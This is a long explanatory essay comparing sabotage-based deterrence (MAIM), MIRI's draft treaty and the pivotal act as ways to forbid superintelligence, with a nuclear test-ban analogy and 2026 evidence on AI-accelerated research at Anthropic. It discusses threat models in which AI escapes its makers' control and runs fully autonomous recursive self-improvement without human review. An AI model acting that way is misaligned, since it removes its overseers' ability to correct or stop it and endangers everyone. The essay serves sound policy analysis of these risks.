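# What AI deterrence, a verified treaty and a pivotal act would each forbid

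## What are the three proposals, and what makes up a prohibition?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though several of the richest technology companies are trying to. Writers on AI risk have proposed three ways to stop anyone from building it before it is safe, or from using it to dominate everyone else. Under deterrence, rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Under a verified treaty, states agree to cap or halt AI training and to let one another inspect their compliance. In a pivotal act, a single actor uses its own powerful AI to shut down all the other projects.

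The three proposals use "superintelligence" in its older sense, which is narrower than the one the United States and China recently adopted. In September 2026 the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to call AI in general "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Their "super intelligence" talks are therefore about AI at any level of capability.

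### Why one project endangers everyone

Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. Armies and economies might come to depend on AI until switching it off would do too much damage. Someone might release a dangerous system on purpose. Automated AI research might also advance faster than its safeguards, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about this route in a race between states.

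They call that last process an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. AI-assisted research that people still direct does not count. Their illustration starts with one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and is then copied 10,000 times. Multiplying these gives the work of a million researchers. They assume a far smaller gain, a tenfold overall speed-up, which would still fit ten years of AI development into one. They think loss of control is likely if people start such a process at full speed. This is a judgement, since nobody can safely rehearse the later stages to measure the risk.

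If the project instead succeeds and its owners stay in control, they might hold a strategic monopoly, meaning one state's complete and lasting dominance over its rivals, gained through AI. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from an ordinary military lead. A strategic monopoly would end nuclear deterrence, which an ordinary lead would leave in place. For example, an AI that could find every missile submarine and mobile launcher might leave a rival unable to retaliate.

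A government has reason to fear a rival's AI project whether the project fails or succeeds. Racing makes both outcomes more dangerous, because officials who dread losing the race may accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with the first atomic test, for which the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

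The other two proposals rest mostly on the fear of losing control of ASI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, do not expect humanity to survive a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human survival. They also worry about war, misuse and extreme concentrations of power, but think humanity would probably survive those. Someone who mainly fears loss of control wants nobody to build ASI, their own side included, whereas keeping any side from getting far ahead may be enough for someone who mainly fears a monopoly.

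Restraint by one party does little good under any of these proposals, so each seeks a rule that binds others. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

All of this assumes that ASI is within reach and hard to control, and experts disagree about how great the danger is. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, which Scher and colleagues cite, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

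### Training, chips and compute

Anyone who wants to forbid superintelligence needs something to measure, and the usual choice is computing power, or compute. A modern AI model is a huge collection of numbers called weights. During training, chips process vast amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights until the model performs well. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference.

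Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. FLOP is a total, like the distance a car has covered, and not a speed:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of running

Chip capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at peak and has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 5 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the treaty proposal, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP, and about 30 had done so by 2025. The institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that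 studies the dangers of advanced AI.

Compute appeals to people who draft rules because it is physical and has few suppliers. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML builds. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. They also cite analyses that find a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests. But the same chips can do both training and inference, so an inspector cannot learn how they are being used just by counting them. Scher and colleagues therefore begin their monitoring scheme by distinguishing the two uses.

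### The three proposals

Explaining sabotage-based deterrence requires a distinction from strategy between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. A heavy lock on a bicycle deters a thief by denial, because the theft will probably fail. A camera and the prospect of a fine deter by punishment, because the penalty would outweigh the gain from a successful theft.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project. The paper calls such sabotage a maiming attack, which can range from quietly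 corrupting a training run to firing missiles at a data centre. This is chiefly deterrence by denial, because the attack would stop the project itself. Threats against a rival's other assets would add deterrence by punishment.

MIRI's technical governance team published its draft treaty, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, in November 2025. Under the draft, members of a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a set number of FLOP, restrict research that leads towards ASI, and monitor AI chips so that each side could check on the other. The halt would last until people could develop ASI safely, which might take decades.

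The pivotal act is an older idea, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. In the narrow sense compared here, it is a unilateral use of powerful AI to stop all other dangerous AI projects; Yudkowsky's original definition is wider. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that building a weak, safe AI solves nothing, because somebody else will soon build a stronger one. He concludes that whoever first has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability in every area, must use it to do something big enough to stop others from building dangerous AI. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which AI trains. He does not advocate doing so, but uses the example to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take.

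None of the three is in force, although Hendrycks and colleagues hold that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, since each one's projects are vulnerable to sabotage by the other whether or not anybody has announced a policy. They accept that a stable regime would take more work, including a shared understanding of which provocations lead to which responses. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for the treaty did not yet exist.

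Actual diplomacy has produced much less. The September 2026 agreement between Washington and Beijing set up talks and a channel for AI incidents, but Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that they also agreed humans should stay involved in major military decisions, but did not explain how this would work.

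### The six parts of a prohibition

A ban on building superintelligence has to specify who must obey it, who will detect breaches, and what happens after a breach. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which MIRI lists among the precedents for its draft, is a short document that shows how these parts work. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow in July 1974 to end underground tests of nuclear weapons with yields above 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT.

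| Part | What it settles | The 150-kiloton limit |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | What nobody bound by the rule may do | Test a nuclear weapon underground with a yield above 150 kilotons |
| Whom it binds | Who must obey | The United States and the Soviet Union, wherever they have jurisdiction or control |
| Observable sign | What outsiders can detect that stands in for the act | The strength of the seismic waves from the explosion |
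| Enforcer | Who watches and responds | Each state, watching the other with its own instruments |
| Sanction | What follows a breach | Nothing specified beyond inquiries and consultations |
| Condition for lifting | When the rule ends | At the end of a five-year term if either side gives notice, or on withdrawal |

Most of this comes from the agreement itself, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), but the seismic sign does not. The treaty let each side choose its own means of verification, and both relied mainly on seismic instruments, according to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists. A red line is whatever triggers enforcement, which may be the forbidden act or its sign.

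The gap between a forbidden act and the sign used to detect it caused years of trouble over Soviet nuclear tests. The United States could not measure the yield of a Soviet bomb directly, so seismologists estimated it from seismic waves, using a formula they had calibrated for the American test site in Nevada. The Office of Technology Assessment explained in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, that the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sat on cold, solid rock that carried the waves well, so without a correction, Soviet tests looked much bigger than they were. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed this mistake for incorrect claims that the Soviet Union was cheating.

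The US government often put the uncertainty of even a corrected estimate at a factor of two, meaning the true yield would lie between half and double the estimate in 95 cases out of 100. For an estimate of 150 kilotons, that range was 75 to 300. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that better methods and calibration of the Soviet site could cut the factor to about 1.3, narrowing the range to roughly 115 to 195 kilotons.

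In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". The congressional study examined the claim a year later and found it weak. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might come out above the 150-kiloton limit, but about as many American tests did too when analysts treated them the same way. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, measurement error will make half its tests appear slightly over the limit. Statistical studies found the Soviet record consistent with compliance.

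This kind of noise is less likely to hide repeated cheating than a single violation. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each oversized test had a one-in-five chance of producing an unmistakable reading. The chance of at least one such reading in ten tests would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The two governments had an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations.

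An AI treaty would use FLOP to estimate a model's capability, much as seismic waves were used to estimate the size of a nuclear test, but FLOP is in one respect a less reliable measure. The rock under Kazakhstan doesn't change, so one good calibration lasts. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the same amount of training compute produces a more capable model as algorithms and data improve, so a limit that is safe when negotiators agree on it may not be safe a few years later.

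The test ban treaty created no inspectorate and named no penalty. A violator risked the other side abandoning the limit too. That risk seems to have mattered, because both countries announced in 1976 that they would respect the limit, long before the treaty took legal effect in December 1990. New protocols that year added on-site inspection for tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons. For those above 50 kilotons, they also added a second method of measuring yield, based on the underground shock wave.

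The treaty renewed itself every five years unless one side objected, and either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. Neither side had to show that large tests had become harmless before the ban could end. Scher and colleagues set a harder condition for ending their ban, because someone would have to judge that superintelligence had become safe to build before anyone had built it.

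## What does sabotage-based deterrence forbid?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) forbids an act only in the sense that a state that commits it should expect sabotage. MAIM has no treaty text, and Hendrycks and colleagues present it as a description of how rival states will behave. They deny calling for attacks on AI facilities.

The paper uses the term "destabilizing AI project" for what would provoke sabotage, but never defines it exactly. In the abstract, the trigger is an aggressive bid for unilateral dominance. Later in the paper, a state can expect to lose its project if any rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. The second wording is much wider because it depends on a rival's beliefs, not the builder's aims. A government with no hostile plans could still provoke an attack, since an AI that escaped its makers' control would endanger everyone.

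### Bids for dominance and the intelligence recursion

Sabotage-based deterrence most clearly forbids a government programme to build superintelligence before anyone else. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, suggested such a "Manhattan Project" in 2024. Hendrycks and colleagues picture it as a desert compound full of AI chips and top researchers, with the stated goal of a strategic monopoly. China could watch the compound by satellite and would have strong reason to stop the project. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks added that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers went missing.

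MAIM's more specific red line is the intelligence recursion, which a company could carry out as easily as a government. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes a post on X in which Hendrycks gave the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 fast copies of one AI doing the work of a million researchers. Hendrycks guessed in the interview that OpenAI had about 200 researchers, so on these figures the recursion would multiply such a company's research labour by 5,000. Progress would speed up by much less, partly because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. But even at the tenfold overall speed-up that the paper assumes, a rival that took three months to notice and respond would face the equivalent of two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

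They draw the line at full autonomy because human review is the last safeguard and the main limit on the project's speed. If people check everything the AIs do, the project can move no faster than those people can read. Removing human review makes the project faster and more dangerous, and a race gives every developer a reason to remove it.

A recursion also combines the two things governments fear most, a rival getting decisively ahead and a loss of control over AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. This is its reply to critics who doubt that either superpower could get decisively ahead when American and Chinese AI are only months apart. If the recursion's owners lost control of it instead, even their allies would be in danger. And a state can give up recursion and still keep most of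 what it wants from AI, which it could not do under a ban on all advanced models.

Some other alarming capabilities would not call for sabotage between superpowers. Hendrycks and colleagues list advanced hacking, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research as capabilities that policymakers should watch. But in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks said virology would give the superpowers a reason to cooperate, because both fear terrorists with biological weapons. He thought some forms of hacking might prompt sabotage, but he was more worried about AI that could find nuclear submarines or design a working missile shield.

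The prohibition is also meant to be temporary. MAIM forbids one state from rushing through a recursion alone, but Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will eventually run a slow one together, under joint supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement on sharing the benefits.

### Data centres must stay within reach

A state might try to escape the threat by making its data centres impossible to attack. MAIM has a secondary rule against this, modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side knowing that it could not survive the other's retaliation. A good missile shield would remove that fear and might tempt its owner to strike first, so the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such shields. A fortified data centre would similarly let its owner run a recursion without fear of interruption. Hendrycks and colleagues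 want formal understandings that nobody will build one. They warn that even rumours of fortification could convince a rival that a bid for dominance had begun.

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that fortification would work. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. The world's largest supercomputer would be hard to cool underground and even harder to enlarge later. Rivals could still hack it, recruit insiders or sabotage its construction. The rule against fortification may therefore be most useful because breaking it would warn rivals. A huge excavation is much easier to see than a change in how researchers use their AIs, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that fortified its project while refusing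 inspection would have confirmed its hostile intentions.

Sabotage-based deterrence would also, in practice, require each superpower to leave its AI companies somewhat open to the other's spies. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to protect their models from well-funded terrorists and disloyal staff, but not to try to keep out the best foreign intelligence agencies. Keeping them out would take years, and American companies would have to part with their many Chinese researchers and move everyone else to an isolated site. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that these measures would raise the risk of escalation.

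Another recommendation is to build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would not kill the people living nearby. This makes sense, but a satellite picture would not show whether a remote compound was one of these data centres or the forbidden Manhattan Project.

### What states and companies may still do

MAIM sets no cap on the size of a training run, the number of chips a country may own or the general ability of its models. Hendrycks and colleagues place it between unrestricted acceleration and a pause. Companies may keep selling AI services to the public, and inspections under MAIM are partly meant to prevent attacks on data centres that only run chatbots. Researchers may use AI to help build better AI, because a recursion begins only when AI does the work fully autonomously.

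Economic and military rivalry would also continue. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks said the superpowers could keep competing in robotics, AI chips and drones. *Superintelligence Strategy* urges governments to build chip factories at home, secure their supply of drones and use AI in military command and cyberattacks, with people approving the gravest decisions. It also encourages them to spy on rival AI projects and prepare cyberattacks against them, because deterrence depends on a believable threat. Separate controls on chips and models would deal with terrorists.

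The permission to build military AI is hard to reconcile with the ban on dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues list next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure as possible "superweapons". They think such weapons could let a state subdue its enemies without disturbing nuclear deterrence. Yet they also advise states to build drones and AI hacking tools, and they say that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities. They don't say how large. If any big lead counts, a country that competed very successfully in the permitted fields might still have its data centres attacked. Hendrycks's examples in the interview suggest a narrower test of whether the AI threatens a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

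### The dispute over the red line

David Abecassis, who helped write MIRI's draft treaty, also wrote *Refining MAIM*. He agrees with Hendrycks that states will act against a rival that is building superintelligence, but he thinks the red line is in the wrong place. He argues that a useful red line is one that a state must cross to do what the line is meant to prevent, that rivals can monitor, and that they can explain clearly in advance.

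He objects that a recursion comes too late to be the trigger for sabotage. Once a rival has deployed AIs capable of running one, it could quickly turn them to something decisive, such as a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal, even if they had only been doing ordinary software development, which MAIM allows. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it.

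They are probably right if a recursion takes two years, but two months would leave a government little time to detect it, become confident in its finding and carry out a successful attack.

Progress towards the line is also gradual. Abecassis compares this with "salami slicing", in which an aggressor takes such thin slices of territory that no single one seems worth a war. AI might do slightly more of a laboratory's research each month, without any one month's increase being enough for a rival to justify sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Courts likewise apply words such as "reasonable" without defining them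 in advance. Talks could make the AI line clearer over time, and a state could use a small act of sabotage to signal that a rival had gone too far.

This reply shows that a vague threshold can still deter. But everyone knows when a national blackout has happened, whereas with gradual automation a government may be unsure whether anything has happened.

Abecassis also objects that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Even developers could not predict how good their next model would be at finding software flaws. Training a model to write programs will probably also make it better at AI research, and developers can improve it further after training by giving it new tools. A red line that caught every relevant advance would therefore have to cover most frontier development, including much that MAIM permits. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that sudden advances and poor visibility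 make conflict more likely. They say that any race to superintelligence has this problem and that MAIM would reduce it. They may be right, but that does not help a government decide which models to worry about.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals open their data centres to inspection. The last objection, from Abecassis, is that this is circular, because a state cannot threaten to punish breaches it cannot detect, and it would need the inspections to detect them. He thinks a state could avoid this problem only by threatening something else, such as a rival's ordinary AI services or assets unrelated to AI, which would look much like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage, since most AI laboratories have weak security, and let formal verification develop later. This solves the problem if the espionage is good enough.

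Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a line at recursion proves too close to superintelligence, inspections developed under MAIM could support earlier lines with a wider margin of safety. Abecassis would draw earlier lines from the start, perhaps at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. Inspectors could monitor these activities much more easily, but the world would wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI. His approach would be safer if recursions are fast or hard to detect, and events in 2026 give some evidence of how hard they might be to detect.

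### Could a rival have seen the line crossed in 2026?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined the performance of released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

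The estimate is rough. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the test results, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The public also cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it.

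A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. In her account, AI capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that developers use. Suppose that compute and methods had each been contributing one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To reach four while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so researchers have to improve them three times as fast. Cotra then assumes that labour and chips for experiments matter equally in finding better methods:

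speed of discovery ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If the supply of chips for experiments stays the same, tripling the speed of discovery takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelve times.

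By this measure Anthropic was still far from the recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. On the same assumptions, a tenfold overall speed-up would require methods to improve 19 times as fast, which would take about 360 times the labour. No company could hire that many researchers, though one might be able to run that many copies of an AI. Cotra warns that the acceleration could be self-reinforcing, and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

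This evidence does not show that Anthropic had crossed MAIM's line. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but that it had not reached the point where AI fully designs its own successor. People still directed the research, and MAIM permits AI to assist them, however much it speeds them up.

Anthropic has its own, lower threshold, which Cotra summarises. It is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. Even with this simpler threshold, it was hard to tell when it had been crossed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate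 in the private version of the same document was just below two, with a higher true figure considered plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Cotra concluded in early November that Anthropic had passed the doubling threshold. Later that month, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A company can sensibly take precautions based on a forecast, but a foreign government that acted on the same basis would be sabotaging a project for something the project had not yet done.

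An outside state could easily have learned what Anthropic was aiming for. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October share filing as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, its core business plan. The speed of progress was harder to see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he points out that someone who looked only at the released models could conclude that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. Only the unreleased models show that this is wrong, and a foreign government would need spies or a cooperative company to learn about them.

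Spies might obtain the same files that METR saw, but they would have to interpret them without the company's help, and some would be of little use. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of problems including the sample size and question wording. Spies also could not tell from a measurement of speed whether people are still in charge. A laboratory might double its pace while people approve every important decision, or run a true recursion that moves slowly at first because it lacks chips.

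On the evidence available in late 2026, a rival could have known that Anthropic was approaching the line, but would probably have struggled to tell whether the company had crossed it. The rival might attack research that MAIM permits, or wait for proof and act too late. METR's assessment took 11 weeks with the company's cooperation. During a recursion at ten times the normal pace, AI would make about two years' worth of normal progress in that time.

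## Who enforces the deterrence, and can sabotage do the job?

Under MAIM, each rival state watches the others' AI projects, decides for itself whether one has gone too far, and carries out the sabotage. There are no inspectors, court or police, and no state needs permission to act. A project is therefore safe only if every state that could sabotage it is willing to tolerate it.

Most of the debate concerns the United States and China. But the analyst Oscar Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI (*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*). An understanding between the United States and China would not bind Russia.

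Under MAIM, the state that judges whether a rival's AI project is dangerous is also competing with that rival. Sabotaging an American project would help Chinese companies even if the project was harmless, and nobody else would have to review the evidence first. The United States and the Soviet Union judged each other's nuclear tests too, but a government that suspected a breach of the 150-kiloton limit asked for consultations, whereas under MAIM it attacks. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, three analysts at the research organisation RAND, called such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, since a bid for total dominance is what threatens everyone else. That is a fair answer when a state really is seeking dominance, but it doesn't address the case where a rival has misjudged the project.

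### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, from mild to severe, so that the target has a chance to back down before things get worse.

The bottom rung is espionage, which damages nothing but helps a state decide whether to go further. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil the work so that a model turns out worse than its makers expected. The attacker can deny involvement. The third is an overt cyberattack, which disrupts the project openly. The fourth is a physical strike on a data centre, which Hendrycks and colleagues think is probably unnecessary. The top rung is wider hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. Only this last rung is clearly deterrence by punishment, since the attacks below it work by making the project fail.

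Delaney gives a longer list of escalating steps, which includes assassinating leading researchers and, at the extreme, using nuclear weapons. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before it.

Governments have plenty of experience with the milder forms of sabotage. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, cite American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyberattacks on North Korea's, and the Allies' sabotage of German nuclear research in the Second World War. But they add that states have usually reserved sabotage for wartime, and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China. They would like an escalation ladder with no large jumps in severity, but the jump from a cyberattack to a missile is hard to make smaller.

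The more covert forms of sabotage have a different problem, which is that the target may not realize it was attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early acts of sabotage can tell a rival it has crossed a line. They also say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who was responsible. Both claims may be true, but they are unlikely to be true of the same attack. Training runs also fail by accident, and a company that blames faulty hardware has learned nothing about what a foreign government will tolerate.

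### Does sabotage stop a project or only slow it?

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing partly on earlier work by Mazarr. Three concern the red line. The other four are that the enforcer can carry out its threat, the enforcer is willing to do so, the threatened penalty outweighs the gain from crossing the line, and the target responds to incentives.

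Abecassis doubts that states can stop an AI project by sabotage. He concludes that they would delay it, but its owners would still get the result. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference before the run ended. They could then return to the last good copy and lose only the work done since. Attacks on the hardware would have to reach a great many chips of different designs, run by different operators who can switch off the power once they realise what is happening. Missiles and drones would also have trouble hitting enough targets.

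His main historical example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. If an attack destroyed the same share of the chips in a 100-day training run, and the rest carried on as before, the run would take about 112 days (100 ÷ 0.89), and a 12-day delay would not persuade any government to give up a bid for world dominance.

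But Stuxnet is only one case, and it targeted centrifuges. A worm that has to stay hidden may also do less damage than an open attack. The 11% figure shows that sophisticated sabotage can leave most of its targets working, but we can't use it to estimate how much damage a determined state could do to a data centre.

Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people play the governments and companies in an AI race. The American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. He had not yet seen a game in which unrestricted spying, cyberwarfare or even physical strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is limited. The games are also weak evidence of what sabotage can do, because the organisers have to decide how much damage each attack does, and their assumptions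 can determine whether projects recover.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are much more fragile. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in enormous buildings that give off a lot of heat, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Mazarr disagrees in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where he counts hundreds of AI-related targets in each country and says that neither country could hit the other's without nuclear weapons. The dispute is partly about what has to be destroyed. A state would need to hit hundreds of sites to cripple a whole national industry, but perhaps only a few to interrupt a single recursion, if it knew which ones.

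Nobody has seen a superpower try to stop AI progress through sabotage, and in April 2025 Abecassis asked why no one had observed any such sabotage. In 2026, however, Iran sent swarms of drones at American data centres in the Gulf the day after the United States and Israel launched their first strikes on Iran. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still offline months later, and Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026) reported that some customer data was permanently lost. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed to have hit Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

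Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres are poor evidence about whether China would attack data centres in Virginia or Texas in peacetime. Iran was already at war, and the buildings stood in small neighbouring countries. Nor was Iran enforcing anything like MAIM. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the sites became targets because they also served the American military.

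The drone strikes are better evidence about what happens to a data centre afterwards. Six months after the drones hit, Amazon still had no recovery date and was telling customers to move elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. That is a long time in AI, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja, although the customers had somewhere to move, as Abecassis's argument would suggest. A company training one very large model would probably find moving harder than most of Amazon's customers, because few sites have enough chips. Tom's Hardware also reported that the Emirates were considering underground data centres, the kind of fortification that MAIM is supposed to discourage.

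Whether a six-month delay helps the attacker depends on what it fears. Wildeford and Delaney estimate in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. A six-month delay would have erased that lead, which would have helped China if it mainly feared an American monopoly. If it mainly feared loss of control, the same dangerous system would still arrive six months later, and the delay would help only if somebody used it to make the system safer.

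Hendrycks and Khoja want to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. That would take repeated sabotage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each successful attack delays the project by six months, that each attack has an 80% chance of success, and that a single failure lets the project finish. A three-year delay would take six successes in a row, which has a probability of 0.8^6, or about 26%. In practice, the chance of success could fall with each attempt. Barnett and Scher ask whether the number of usable methods might shrink to zero as each side fixes the weaknesses the other has exploited.

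### Would states make the threat, and would it deter?

A state that can sabotage a rival may still hold back for fear of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point to the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to weigh that risk before attacking an American data centre, and its leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use such American threats as evidence that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. If the threats work, they should also deter a cyberattack on an American AI project.

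Physical strikes would be even riskier. Delaney notes that the United States apparently could not tell whether an incoming Chinese long-range missile carried a nuclear warhead, so it might mistake a conventional strike on a data centre for the start of a nuclear war.

Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could exploit this fear by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortifying its projects and hiding its progress. They call the strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreements. A defender of MAIM, commenting beneath their essay, accepted that a threat of all-out retaliation could protect a project much as fortifying it would, though it would reduce stability. A government could therefore escape MAIM without fortifying its projects.

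Governments now treat training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion could change fast after a frightening event, but the threat has to be believable before a state starts a recursion. Mazarr, writing in early 2026, found little sign of that. By most accounts, Chinese experts did not expect a sudden and decisive disadvantage, and American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there.

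Rehman and colleagues raised a different objection, which applies even if the threat is believable. A state loses its project whether it obeys MAIM and halts or disobeys and is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to escape sabotage.

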